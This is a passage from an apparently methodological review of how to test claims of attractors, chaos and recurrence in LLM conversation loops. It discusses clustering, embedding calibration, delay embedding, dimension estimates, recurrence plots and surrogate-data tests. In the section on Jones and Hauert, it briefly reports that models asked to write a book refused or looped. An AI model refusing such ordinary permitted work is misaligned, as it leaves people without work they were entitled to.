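step lengths, where α is the fraction of the distance that the pull removes at each step. With α = 0.1, this is about 2.3 step lengths. Tacheny defines an attractor as the average direction of a cluster of embeddings, and by analogy no actual reply need be very close to that average. Distance from the opening levels off in such a system, but it also levels off when cosine distance approaches its practical ceiling, so a plateau alone can't show that there is a pull.

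### Clusters that the method must find

To count visits and departures, a researcher has to divide the space into regions. A popular method, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It returns k clusters even if the data have no distinct groups.

Suppose a conversation drifts along a straight line at constant speed for forty turns. Clustering with k = 4 can cut the line into four equal pieces. The labels then show four stays of ten turns and three sudden jumps, which look like metastable states with rapid transitions. With k = 8, they would show eight stays of five turns. The choice of k also affects how often two runs end in different clusters. If the k clusters are equally common, two unrelated endings differ with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two clusters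 and 92% for twelve. Stochastic floors from studies with different numbers of clusters are therefore not comparable.

Kaplanski used twelve clusters and repeated part of the analysis with other numbers of clusters. When he extended some runs by fifty steps, he kept the components and cluster boundaries from the original thirty-step experiment. If he had recomputed them, later turns could have moved the boundaries and so changed which cluster an early turn belonged to. Setting the boundaries on separate data also keeps the tested runs from influencing them. But the clusters may still not be real, because fixed boundaries will divide even a steady drift along a straight line into pieces. A histogram of positions would reveal such a drift, because it would show no gaps at the boundaries.

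Other methods can return no clusters. Tacheny looks for stretches of consecutive turns in which each text is similar enough to the one before and none is too far from the group's centre, with some allowance for outliers. The negation loop had no stable cluster by this test. But the test needs a threshold for "similar enough", and the meaning of any threshold depends on the encoder. Ko and Geiping instead group endings by the model that produced them, then compute a basin separation score.

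### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0. But trained encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have a high similarity.

Tacheny's calibration study compared six encoders on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. People rated about a quarter of the test pairs at 0.8 or higher, but the share of pairs whose cosine reached 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5%, depending on the encoder. With encoders that give most pairs a high cosine, a researcher who treats 0.8 as "the same meaning" would find stable clusters almost anywhere.

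Calibrated similarity corrects the scale by passing the cosine through an increasing function fitted to human ratings. One version is

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ac + b)))

where c is the cosine, and a and b are fitted separately for each encoder. On new pairs from the same collection, 79 to 86% of those with a calibrated similarity of at least 0.8 also had a human rating that high, whichever encoder and fitted function Tacheny used. With raw cosines, the range was 29 to 73%.

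Tacheny found that the calibrated values did not match human ratings in two other collections, where people had judged relatedness under different instructions. Nearly all the texts in the original collection were single sentences, so the scale may not fit replies of several paragraphs.

Calibration also cannot correct an encoder that ranks pairs in the wrong order of similarity, because it applies an increasing function, which preserves their order. Any two of the six encoders disagreed about which of two pairs was more similar in 8% to 15% of comparisons. In earlier work on loops, Tacheny argues that the classification depends only on the order of similarities, so raw cosines would lead to the same conclusions. That holds for nearest neighbours, and for thresholds if the researcher converts them too, but not for averages. For example, similarities of 0.5 and 0.9 have a lower average than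 two similarities of 0.72. Squaring all four values preserves their order but gives the first two the higher average.

### Length, format and topic

An embedding also reflects properties that may be unrelated to the claim. If replies shrink from three paragraphs to one line, or change from prose to bullet points, their embeddings may converge because their format does. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) chose its encoder because it responds to rhetorical form as well as meaning. A researcher can check for effects of length and format by comparing replies of similar length and by rewriting a sample in one common format before embedding it. The number of turns also matters. When *PsychoPass* (2026) trimmed all its conversations to six turns, different features of their trajectories became important for prediction.

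Topic usually has a large effect on the embeddings, and Ko and Geiping remove it by subtracting from each embedding the average of all replies on the same topic. This suits their comparison of models that debate the same topics, but it can hide convergence between topics. Suppose every conversation spends its first half on its own topic and its second half on identical ritual thanks. Each topic's average then lies halfway between the embedding of the topic and that of the thanks. After subtraction, conversations on two topics are exactly as far apart in the second half as in the first, even though their replies have become identical. Tests of whether different openings lead to the same place should therefore also report distances calculated without this subtraction.

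Repeating the analysis with a second encoder guards against the peculiarities of the first. Kaplanski requires at least two of three encoders to agree on whether a loop's recurrence is high, medium or low. This check is weaker if the encoders are closely related, as in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, where the ranking of models was consistent across three encoders from one family. Agreement between encoders also can't reveal features of the text that none of them captures. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, a larger second encoder confirmed that humans moved further than models, but word frequencies still gave the opposite result.

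## Delay embedding, dimension estimates and recurrence plots

A judge's score or a text embedding discards most of a conversation's state. Physicists have a similar problem when a system has many changing parts but they can record only one quantity, such as the temperature at a weather station. Around 1980, they found that a short history of that quantity can stand in for the full state if the system is deterministic. Researchers use such histories to estimate how many variables govern the motion and how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. Claims of low dimension or chaos usually rest on these estimates, so testing those claims includes checking whether conversations meet the conditions the estimates require.

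### Rebuilding the state from past measurements

A point moves around a circle at constant speed, and a camera records only its horizontal position. Each recorded position fits two places on the circle, one on the upper half and one on the lower. The previous position shows which half the point is on, because the point moves left on one half and right on the other. Two successive measurements therefore identify the state.

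A delay vector extends this idea to more measurements. Bradley and Kantz (2015), in *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*, write it as

R(t) = [y(t), y(t − τ), …, y(t − (m − 1)τ)]

where y is the measured quantity, τ is the delay between values, and m, the embedding dimension, is the number of values. Delay embedding has nothing to do with text embeddings, despite the name.

Floris Takens proved in 1981 that delay vectors can represent the full state of a deterministic system. If the states form a smooth space of dimension d, and each delay vector has m > 2d entries, then under almost any smooth measurement, different states have different delay vectors. The trajectory of delay vectors is then a smoothly distorted copy of the true one. The distortion preserves dimensions and Lyapunov exponents, so a researcher can estimate both from the copy.

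The factor of two comes from counting unknowns. Specifying one state takes d numbers, so specifying a pair takes 2d. Two states share a delay vector only if m equations hold at once, one for each value in the vector. When m is greater than 2d, there are more equations than unknowns, and typically no such pair exists. For the circle, d is 1, so the theorem requires three values. Two are enough when the measurement is horizontal position, but with another measurement the two-value delay vectors might trace a figure of eight, and a third value would be needed to separate the two states that share the crossing point.

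Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli later showed that m only has to exceed twice the dimension of the attractor, no matter how large the surrounding space is. This makes the method appealing for conversations, because the space of possible transcripts is enormous. If late turns stayed on a two-dimensional attractor and the other conditions held, five successive values of one score would identify the state.

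### Choosing the delay and the number of values

In theory, almost any delay works. With real data, a very short delay makes the values in each vector nearly equal, so noise hides the differences between them. A very long delay can fold the reconstructed trajectory onto itself. A common choice is the first delay at which the autocorrelation reaches zero. Another is the delay at the first minimum of the average mutual information, which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another and captures relationships that correlation misses. Bradley and Kantz warn that a delay that suits prediction may not suit dimension estimation.

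Delays also use up data. With m = 7, a conversation of thirty turns yields 24 delay vectors if the delay is one turn, but only 12 if it is three.

To choose m, many researchers use the false nearest neighbours algorithm. For each delay vector, it finds the nearest neighbour and compares the measurements that follow the two vectors. If those measurements differ by much more than the vectors do, the vectors were neighbours only because m was too small to separate their states. The algorithm increases m until such false neighbours become rare.

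In *On the convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours algorithm*, Śpiewak (2026) proved the first rigorous results about where the algorithm stops. For a long, noise-free record of a sufficiently chaotic system, the chosen m typically lies between the dimension of the set the trajectory fills and one more than the dimension of the state space. For the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, this means m is at most 3, while Takens' theorem requires 7. A reconstruction with so few values may cross itself, but a recent probabilistic theory shows that the crossings affect a negligible share of states, so prediction still works.

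Śpiewak's results do not cover noise, and the algorithm would probably fail on a sampled conversation. Two nearly identical histories can have different next replies because the model sampled different tokens. With more data, the nearest neighbours get closer together but their next values do not, so more of them look false at every m. With little data and a large m, the nearest vectors are already far apart, so few of them fail the comparison. A second test, meant for this case, compares the difference between the next values with the overall spread of the data. If a researcher sets that test too loosely, the algorithm reports a modest m only because the data have too few close neighbours.

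### Where a conversation breaks the assumptions

Sampling breaks the assumption of determinism. Bradley and Kantz explain that a system with noise in its dynamics fills every dimension of any delay space. The estimated dimension of a sampled loop should therefore keep rising with the embedding dimension m until there are too few data to estimate it. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but a loop with limited memory then ends in a cycle. Strictly, a finite set of points has dimension zero, so a nonzero estimate can only describe how the points are arranged over some range of distances.

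The theorem also assumes a stationary system, whose rule and state space stay the same. An append loop fails this condition because its transcript keeps growing. A run that is still moving away from its opening also fails it, because its early and late turns belong to different regimes. Bradley and Kantz suggest analysing parts of a record separately to see whether the results change, but splitting a thirty-turn conversation in half leaves only fifteen turns in each part.

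Measurement noise is a separate problem from sampling. A judge model may score the same reply differently each time, and each wrong score affects m delay vectors. Delay embedding also requires a smooth measurement, and many scores aren't smooth. If a debater rates its support for a proposition from 1 to 5, a huge number of different states share each rating, and a small change of state usually doesn't change the rating.

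Jaroslav Stark and colleagues extended Takens' theorem to systems with outside influences. *Generalized synchronization in the presence of dynamical noise* (2025) gives the version for a system driven by a second, deterministic system. If the two systems' states have dimensions d₁ and d₂, then 2(d₁ + d₂) + 1 or more values measured on the driven system alone are typically enough to reconstruct both states. In a chat, one could then recover the user's state from the model's replies, but only if the user also followed a smooth deterministic rule.

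The version of the delay embedding theorem that allows random influences seems closer to a sampled conversation. *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms* explains that delay vectors still represent the states for almost every sequence of random shocks, but the reconstruction depends on that sequence, so the researcher has to know it. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can record the random numbers behind each token. Even so, two similar delay vectors may represent different states if they come from different random numbers. Token choice is also discontinuous, because a tiny change in a probability can change which token the model picks.

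A more basic reason not to rely on delay embedding here is that physicists use it when the state is hidden, whereas a researcher who runs a conversation loop can save the whole transcript, copy it and restart the conversation from exactly the same state. Delay vectors are still useful for prediction, which does not require determinism. Bradley and Kantz describe a method that finds past moments with similar recent histories and treats what followed them as a sample of what may come next. A researcher could use this method to check an observable. If the last three scores predict the next one better than the last score alone, the last score leaves out something that affects future scores.

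### Dimension from close pairs

The usual estimate of an attractor's dimension, which Grassberger and Procaccia introduced in 1983, counts how many pairs of points lie close together. The correlation sum is

C(ε) = (number of pairs closer than ε) / (number of all pairs)

Halving ε cuts the number of close pairs to a half for points spread along a line and to a quarter for points spread over a surface. In general, C(ε) is proportional to ε^D at small distances, where D is the correlation dimension. For example, if halving ε reduces C from 0.08 to 0.01, D is 3. Researchers estimate D by plotting log C against log ε and measuring the slope where the plot is straight.

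A Theiler window excludes all pairs of points separated by fewer than w time steps. Without it, the analysis would count successive points on a smooth trajectory, which lie close together only because the system has had little time to move and which form a line whatever the dimension of the attractor. *Recurrence Plots for the Analysis of Complex Systems* (Marwan, Romano and colleagues, 2007) reports two suggestions for w: the time over which the measurement stays correlated with itself, and (m − 1)τ, the time that a delay vector spans. Conversations need such a window because each reply usually continues the topic of the one before. If the embeddings come from overlapping windows of text, w should be at least the length of the overlap.

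### How many turns an estimate needs

Eckmann and Ruelle derived a limit on the dimension that a given number of points can support. To measure a slope, the researcher needs pairs at a range of distances. Suppose the smallest useful distance is a tenth of the attractor's size. If the dimension is D, only about one pair in 10^D is that close. N points form about N²/2 pairs, so at least some close pairs remain only if

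D ≤ 2 log₁₀ N

At the limit itself, the expected number of such pairs is already down to one half. For Lyapunov exponents, which need close neighbours around individual points, the limit is half as large:

| Points | Pairs | Highest dimension | Highest dimension for Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 3,000 | about 4.5 million | 7.0 | 3.5 |
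| 20,000 | about 200 million | 8.6 | 4.3 |

These data requirements are lenient. In *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, Marwan (2010) considers a distance of one tenth of the attractor's size too large, and smaller distances require more data. A stricter rule that Bradley and Kantz cite requires more than 42^D points, or about 74,000 for three dimensions.

A thirty-turn conversation cannot support a dimension estimate above about 3. An estimate below 3 does not show that the true dimension is low, because a short record can give a low value for any system. This problem undermined some early claims of low-dimensional chaos in climate records.

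Pooling runs can help if they have all reached the same region. A hundred conversations of thirty turns give 3,000 points, and points from different runs can't be close merely because they occurred close together in time. If the runs are still approaching the region, the estimate describes their approach, and if they have reached several regions, it mixes them together.

### The dimension of next-token predictions

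In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) built a trajectory from tokens, which are far more plentiful than turns. They gave a model an existing text and recorded, at every position, the log probability it assigned to each possible next token. These long vectors formed the trajectory. When two of them are close, the model assigns similar probabilities to the next token at those two positions.

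They applied this to the first 20,000 tokens of each of the sixty longest articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With well-trained models, the average dimension was about 6.5. It was typically above 10 for randomly shuffled text, about 5 for computer code and 1.83 for explicitly repetitive patterns. The estimate also depends on the model. For one article, which contains a long list of obscure scholars, it ranged from 3.14 to 8.49 across seven models.

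The estimate of 6.5 is below the limit of 8.6 for 20,000 points, but it is based on a narrow range of distances. Du and Tanaka-Ishii fit the slope where C(ε) lies between 20/(N(N − 1)) and 1/N. For N = 20,000, C grows a thousandfold over this range. At a dimension of 6.5, the distance ε grows only by a factor of 1000^(1/6.5), or about 2.9, whereas the limit was calculated assuming a factor of ten. A straight line over such a short range is weak evidence of the same structure at many scales. Du and Tanaka-Ishii acknowledge that a finite sequence need not follow a power law and treat the estimate as a useful description of complexity.

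In one experiment, eight models continued a list of random names to a total of about 1,024 tokens. Their average dimension estimates ranged from 3.54 to 8.89, so some exceeded 6.0, the limit for that many points. Ranking the models by these estimates gave almost the same order as a separate text-completion benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.952. The estimate can therefore be useful for comparing models even where it isn't a credible count of variables.

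Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe the decay of text into repetition or incoherence as a collapse into a lower-dimensional attractor. To test their measure, they had GPT-4o write normal and deliberately bad answers to twenty questions. The measure averaged 5.04 for normal answers, 3.80 for repetitive ones, 3.96 for incoherent ones and 4.51 for bland ones. Because all three kinds of bad answer scored lower than normal ones, a low value does not by itself show that a model is stuck in a loop. GPT-4o wrote these answers on request, so they also provide no evidence that a conversation falls into such a state or returns to it after a disturbance.

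The study also tried delay embedding, but joining several successive vectors made almost no difference to the dimension after an adjustment for noise. The researchers infer that a single vector already encodes much of the text's long-term structure. However, an observable can have the right dimension without identifying the state. For example, the circle and the camera's record of horizontal positions are both one-dimensional, but nearly every horizontal position matches two points on the circle.

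### How fast neighbours separate

To estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent from a recording, a researcher finds two moments when the system was in nearly the same state, far enough apart in time, and follows what happened after each. If the distance starts at δ(0) and grows as

δ(k) ≈ δ(0) · e^(λk)

then λ is the exponent. The researcher averages the logarithm of the distance over many such pairs and measures its slope against k. A single pair gives only a rough value. In the logistic map with a = 3.9, the starting values 0.400 and 0.401 were 0.23 apart after fourteen steps. This growth by a factor of 230 implies an exponent of about 0.39 per step, while the long-run average is about 0.5.

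Bradley and Kantz consider dimension estimates fairly robust but Lyapunov exponent estimates unstable, because the latter often depend heavily on the algorithm's settings, the length of the data and the noise. Delay embedding also adds spurious exponents. A reconstruction with m coordinates has m exponents, so if the true system has three variables and m is seven, four of the exponents are artefacts, and some of those can be positive.

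Independent replies can also appear to separate exponentially. Suppose the nearest neighbours in a set of unrelated replies are a fifth as far apart as a typical pair. The replies that follow them are also unrelated, so they are about as far apart as a typical pair. The distance has grown fivefold in one turn, which gives an apparent exponent of ln 5, or about 1.6. The growth stops at the next turn, whereas a real exponent would need steady growth over several turns.

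A researcher with a conversation loop can create neighbours and does not have to search for them. They can copy a transcript, change one word, continue both versions with greedy decoding and measure the distance between them at each turn. The distance can still grow only over a small range. If the change initially moves the embedding by 0.01 and unrelated replies are 0.8 apart, the distance can grow by a factor of 80 at most. At an exponent of 1 per turn, it reaches that limit in four to five turns. The initial change also cannot be made arbitrarily small, because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes one token.

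### Reading a recurrence plot

A recurrence plot requires less of the data than a dimension estimate. It is a grid that marks every pair of times at which the trajectory was in nearly the same place. Marwan and colleagues define its entries as

R(i, j) = 1 if the distance between x(i) and x(j) is at most ε, and 0 otherwise

The main diagonal, where every turn matches itself, is always black. Elsewhere, a diagonal line shows that one stretch of the trajectory followed the same course as another. A vertical line shows that a single state resembles several successive ones, so the system barely changed over those turns.

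Recurrence quantification analysis turns these patterns into numbers. The table applies four common measures to two short conversations in which each letter stands for one message and only identical messages match. It leaves out the main diagonal and counts lines of two or more points:

| Measure | Definition | A B A B A C | A A A A B C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rate | Share of all pairs that recur | 4/15 = 0.27 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
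| Determinism | Share of recurring pairs on diagonal lines | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Laminarity | Share of recurring pairs on vertical lines | 0 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Trapping time | Average length of the vertical lines | no lines | 2.5 turns |

In A B A B A C, the recurring pairs are turns 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, and 1 and 5. The first three pairs form a diagonal line because the sequence A B A at turns 1 to 3 repeats at turns 3 to 5. The pair of turns 1 and 5 is isolated. Reordering the messages doesn't change the recurrence rate, but it can change determinism. In the order A C B A A B, the recurrence rate is still 0.27, but determinism falls to zero.

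In A A A A B C, the conversation gets stuck on one message. Laminarity distinguishes it from the alternating conversation, but determinism does not, because repeating one message also produces diagonal lines. The message lasts for four turns, but the trapping time is 2.5 because leaving out the main diagonal shortens the vertical lines. It would be 4 with the diagonal included. Researchers first applied laminarity and trapping time to heartbeats. *Extended Recurrence Plot Analysis and its Application to ERP Data* reports that these measures revealed steady phases before dangerous heart rhythm disturbances.

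A conversation that settles on one message produces a solid black square in the corner of the recurrence plot where both times are late. A two-message cycle fills that corner with diagonal lines. Steady drift makes the plot fade with distance from the main diagonal, and a brief departure from the usual topics leaves a white band. These patterns can show how long a run stayed in a region and whether it came back, but not why. A model with a fixed house style would produce a plot that is black almost everywhere.

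A cross recurrence plot compares the turns of one run with those of another, so it can be used to test for convergence. If both runs reach the same two-message cycle, the plot has diagonal lines in the corner that compares their late turns, even if one run is a turn behind the other. The comparison requires the same observable and encoder for both runs.

### Thresholds and misleading lines

The threshold ε largely determines what the plot looks like. If it is too small, almost nothing recurs, and if it is too large, almost everything does. Marwan and colleagues list several rules of thumb, such as a few per cent of the largest distance in the data, or five times the standard deviation of the measurement noise. These rules do not transfer easily to text embeddings, because some encoders give even unrelated texts a high similarity. A threshold based on pairs of texts that people judged to have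 the same meaning would be easier to interpret.

Many researchers instead choose ε so that a fixed share of pairs recurs, often 10%. This makes different systems easier to compare, but it guarantees recurrences even if the conversation never returns anywhere. Suppose a conversation drifts in a straight line at constant speed for thirty turns. If the researcher sets the recurrence rate to 13%, the recurring pairs are those one or two turns apart. They form two unbroken diagonal lines, so determinism is 1 even though the conversation never revisits anything. Excluding these pairs with a Theiler window does not solve the problem if the researcher keeps the rate roughly the same, because ε then grows until pairs three and four turns apart recur.

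The name "determinism" is also misleading. *Nonlinear analysis of bivariate data with cross recurrence plots* notes that the measure doesn't really reflect whether a system is deterministic. Marwan computed a determinism of 0.6 for a random process in which each value depends partly on the previous three. Even white noise, whose values are independent, produced a diagonal line 17 points long after delay embedding with m = 6. This happened because neighbouring delay vectors share most of their values.

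Determinism does not reliably separate cycles from chaos either. In Marwan's test of the Rössler system, a standard set of three equations, it stayed near 0.94 while the system changed between periodic and chaotic motion. Some researchers have estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent as the inverse of the longest diagonal line's length. Marwan objects that random data can easily contain a line of length two, which is enough to produce a finite estimate and a false finding of chaos.

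Self-conversation adds a source of diagonal lines unrelated to feedback. If the two instances have different instructions, each reply may resemble the same instance's earlier replies more than its partner's. The plot then marks turns an even number of steps apart as recurrent throughout the run, as it would for a two-step cycle. Plotting each speaker separately removes this pattern.

To follow changes over time, researchers often compute the measures in a moving window. Marwan shows that the results can depend on how the windows are made. For the first 250 points of one random process, determinism was 0.62 when he cut the data into windows before making the plots and 0.81 when he cut up a single large plot. The time assigned to each window also matters. If a researcher labels each window by its first turn, a persona change later in the window can appear in the measures earlier than it happened.

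### Recurrence in human and machine writing

Recurrence plots of conversation predate today's language models. In 2012, Angus, Smith and Wiles introduced conceptual recurrence plots, which compare each utterance in a transcript of human conversation with every other by the concepts they contain. The plots can show, for example, when a speaker takes up the other speaker's topic or returns to an earlier one.

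In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) used recurrence analysis on text from groups of three model instances. The instances had no memory between cycles, but they could send messages and write to a shared store. Stored text gradually decayed, and the software deleted it after about 16 cycles. The only instructions were to explore, play and continue the work. Five of the ten 100-cycle runs used one mix of Claude, Kimi and Gemini models, and the other five used only Kimi and Gemini.

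Each run produced 75,000 to 149,000 words, about as much as a novel. Jones and Hauert cut this text into pieces of 1,000 characters, embedded each piece and fixed the recurrence rate at 10%. To compare texts of different lengths, they analysed blocks of 500 consecutive pieces. They did the same with popular and obscure books from Project Gutenberg. The machine text had higher determinism, much longer diagonal lines and a greater variety of line lengths than the human books.

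The comparison does not show what caused the difference. The machine text consisted of notes and stories that three instances wrote to a store, while the books were finished works. Some groups used the same headings in every cycle, such as an overview and a reflection, and repeated formats alone could produce long diagonal lines. A single model writing a book would have been a useful comparison, but the models that were tried either refused or got stuck in repetitive loops.

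Jones and Hauert also tested whether the text stayed coherent for longer than it remained in the store. They measured determinism and the variety of line lengths separately for each time gap between pieces, and compared the results with 100 randomly shuffled versions of the same text. At gaps longer than 15 cycles, the score combining the two measures was higher than in the shuffled versions in all ten runs. They interpret this as structure that the instances maintained by rereading and rewriting it.

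Shuffling is an easy test to pass, however, because it destroys all order, including the resemblance between neighbouring pieces. If a text stays on each topic for several pieces and happens to return to a topic much later, the later stretch will match the earlier one and form a diagonal line, even if nothing preserved the topic in between. Marwan warns against drawing conclusions about chaos from shuffled data for a similar reason. Shuffling whole blocks of neighbouring pieces would preserve the short-range resemblance and be a stricter test.

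The vocabulary gives better evidence of long-lasting structure. Jones and Hauert found invented names that appeared in only one run and stayed in use for at least 20 cycles, with no gap of more than 10 cycles. Some lasted for almost the whole run, far longer than any single entry in the store. However, all runs began with the same instructions and an empty store, so this result cannot show whether groups with different starting points would converge.

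## Surrogate-data tests and null models for conversations

Comparing a text with shuffled versions of itself, as Jones and Hauert did, is a simple surrogate-data test. The researcher states a mundane explanation for a pattern, such as "the order of the turns doesn't matter", and generates artificial series, called surrogates, that fit this explanation but otherwise resemble the data. If the surrogates show the pattern as strongly as the data do, the mundane explanation is enough to account for it. Such tests became standard in physics during disputes over chaos in climate records and brain waves.

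Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, illustrate the idea with a series full of sudden bursts. It looks complicated, but a very simple process produced it. Each value of x is 90% of the previous value plus random noise, and the recorded value s is proportional to the cube of x:

x(t) = 0.9 · x(t − 1) + noise

s(t) = α · x(t)³

Cubing the values in a time series turns ordinary fluctuations into bursts. Surrogates with the same values and correlations over time have similar bursts, so these two properties are enough to explain the bursts. A judge model scoring a conversation could create similar bursts in its scores if it exaggerates strong emotions.

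### The rank test

The dull explanation is the null hypothesis. To test it, the researcher computes a single number, the test statistic, for the data and for each surrogate. One option is prediction error, where each value is predicted from what followed similar moments elsewhere in the series. If the data contain structure that the null hypothesis leaves out, their prediction error should be smaller than the surrogates'.

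With 19 surrogates, there are 20 series in total, including the data. If the null hypothesis is true, each series is equally likely to have the smallest error, so the data will have it one time in twenty. This gives a one-sided test at the 5% level. A two-sided test at the same level counts both the smallest and the largest values, so it needs 39 surrogates. In general, a false alarm rate of α requires 1/α − 1 surrogates for a one-sided test and 2/α − 1 for a two-sided one. Using more than the minimum can make the test more sensitive.

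A two-sided test suits a statistic that measures asymmetry in time, the average of

[s(t) − s(t − k)]³

where k is a fixed number of steps. A linear Gaussian process has the same statistics when it runs backwards, so for such a process the average is close to zero. If warmth in a conversation builds up slowly over ten turns and collapses in one, the large drop outweighs the small rises and the average is negative.

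Instead of using a rank test, many researchers count how many standard deviations separate the data's statistic from the surrogates' average. Schreiber and Schmitz advise against this because, unlike the rank test, it assumes that the statistic follows a bell curve, and many of these statistics don't.

### How to make surrogates

A random shuffle keeps all the measured values but randomizes their order, so it tests only whether the values are independent of one another.

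Phase-randomised surrogates also keep the resemblance between neighbouring values. A Fourier transform writes the series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its size) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The algorithm keeps the amplitudes, replaces the phases with random angles and adds the waves again. The result has the same mean, variance and autocorrelation as the data, apart from a problem at the ends of the series. But the values change and tend towards a bell curve, so if the data contain bursts, the surrogates will differ from the data for that reason alone.

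Amplitude-adjusted surrogates contain exactly the original values but preserve the autocorrelation only approximately. The algorithm first draws random numbers from a normal distribution and arranges them in the same rank order as the data, so that the largest number is where the largest measurement was. It then randomises the phases of this new series and replaces each number with the measurement of the same rank. When a series is short and strongly correlated, the amplitudes of the surrogate's component waves become too even, which can cause false rejections of the null hypothesis.

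Iterated surrogates reduce the error by alternating two corrections. The algorithm starts with a shuffled copy of the data, then sets each wave's amplitude to match the original data while keeping its current phase. This changes the values in the series, so the algorithm replaces them by rank with the original measurements, which slightly changes the amplitudes again. It repeats both steps until the series stops changing. If it stops after the replacement by rank, the surrogate has exactly the original values and nearly the original amplitudes.

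### What a rejection means

Iterated surrogates test the null hypothesis that a process is linear, has Gaussian random inputs, and is stationary (its rules don't change over time). The hypothesis allows for a distorted measurement, as long as the distortion can be undone. Rejecting the hypothesis means that at least one of the three assumptions is probably false, but the test can't identify which.

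Timmer demonstrated this in *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity*, using a linear, random oscillation that repeated about every ten steps. When the size of its swings rose and fell by 30% over a period of 250 steps, the change was hard to see in a plot, but the test clearly rejected the null hypothesis. It also rejected the null when the duration of the swings varied by 15%. The test statistic was an estimate of correlation dimension, so a careless reader could have taken these results as evidence of a low-dimensional attractor, even though the true dimension was infinite in every case.

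Even if stationarity holds, a rejection shows only that the process is nonlinear or has non-Gaussian inputs. The process may still be random, so the result is not evidence of chaos. A system can also have something like an attractor without the test rejecting the null hypothesis. For example, a random walk with a pull towards a centre is linear and Gaussian, and stationary once it has settled, so a correct test should usually fail to reject the null hypothesis. The walk still approaches the same region from any start and returns there after a push.

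Failing to reject the null hypothesis is also ambiguous. Schreiber and Schmitz tested 1,560 monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of air pressure differences across the Pacific. At least one of the 99 surrogates had a prediction error as low as that of the real series or lower, so the test did not reject the null hypothesis. They thought it most likely that the climate process was nonlinear but that a single monthly series captured too little of it for the test to detect this.

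### False alarms from long correlations

A Fourier transform treats a series as if it repeated forever, with the last value followed by the first. Surrogates therefore preserve the circular autocorrelation, which includes pairs that wrap around from the end to the beginning. If the first and last values differ a lot, the series jumps where it wraps around, and randomising the phases spreads that jump through the whole surrogate.

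In an example by Schreiber and Schmitz, a linear series of 1,500 steps ended far from where it began. Its surrogates were more jagged than the data, and this difference could lead to a false positive for nonlinear structure in a prediction test. When they cut the series to 1,350 steps whose ends matched, the surrogates were no longer more jagged than the data.

Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1993), in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, found that surrogate tests tend to report nonlinearity even in linear series when the coherence time is long. The coherence time is how long a series stays correlated with its past. Comparisons of linear and nonlinear forecasts had the same problem. Part of the difficulty is that the circular and ordinary autocorrelations agree well only at delays much shorter than the record. They found some initial evidence of nonlinearity in one data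 set from a forecasting competition, but were inclined to dismiss it for this reason. A conversation that stays on one topic throughout has a coherence time as long as the record.

### Why Fourier surrogates suit conversations badly

A thirty-turn series contains only 14 waves whose phases can vary freely. It gives a test little structure to detect, and amplitude-adjusted surrogates are least accurate in short series.

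Trends make this worse. Schreiber and Schmitz measure the mismatch at the ends by

(s(1) − s(N))² / Σ(s(t) − mean)²

Fourier-based surrogates treat a series as if it repeated, so a mismatch between its first and last values distorts them. The mismatch can be measured as the squared difference between those two values, divided by the sum of squared deviations from the series mean. This ratio averages about 7% for thirty independent values, compared with 37% for a score that rises in a straight line over thirty turns. Surrogates of the rising score wander up and down without the trend, so almost any statistic that responds to steady change will separate them from the data. The usual remedy, cutting the series until its ends match, can't work for a steady trend. The researcher could subtract the trend first, but in a claim about convergence, the trend may be the approach to the attractor that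 the test is supposed to assess.

Text embeddings add another difficulty because they have many coordinates (Kaplanski's have 1,536). If the algorithm randomises each coordinate separately, it destroys the relations between coordinates, and the surrogates spread out in directions that real text never takes. The test then almost always rejects the null hypothesis. Adding the same random phases to every coordinate preserves those relations. But Kaplanski scales every embedding to length one, and the surrogate vectors would generally have other lengths, so no text could produce them.

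Even a technically perfect test of whether a language model is a linear Gaussian process would be of little interest, since nobody believes that it is one. For conversations, the mundane explanations that matter are a fixed writing style, a shared topic, a gradual trend and chance. Researchers can test these directly because a model, unlike the climate, can be run again under different conditions.

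### Shuffled turns and runs without feedback

Kaplanski's three baselines are shuffling the turns within each run, a no-feedback control, and independent regeneration, which generates each step from only the instructions and the opening. As he describes them, the last two are hard to tell apart, since neither uses any text produced between the opening and the current step.

He attributes a pattern to the loop only if it meets two conditions against every applicable baseline. The statistic must be at least two standard deviations above the baseline's mean, and the difference in means must be at least half the pooled standard deviation. The second condition prevents a negligible difference from counting just because the sample is large. A rank test would not rely on standard deviations.

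One of his statistics is recurrence, the share of pairs of steps more than three apart that lie close together in embedding space:

| Loop | With feedback | No feedback | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0.289 | 0.902 | 0.377 |
| Paraphrase | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.886 |
| Summarise and negate | 0.924 | 0.706 | 0.932 |
| Dialogue | 0.210 | not run | 0.315 |

Only the summarise-and-negate loop had higher recurrence than its no-feedback control, and no loop had higher recurrence than its shuffled version. A loop could also meet the criterion through dwell, the time a run stays in one cluster. But Kaplanski acknowledges that he did not formally test dwell against the baselines, so it remains unknown whether dwell supports an attractor in the other three loops.

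The paraphrase loop's high recurrence, 0.875, is no evidence that feedback traps the model. In the control, the model paraphrases the original sentence forty times, and the results are even more alike because the task and input are the same each time.

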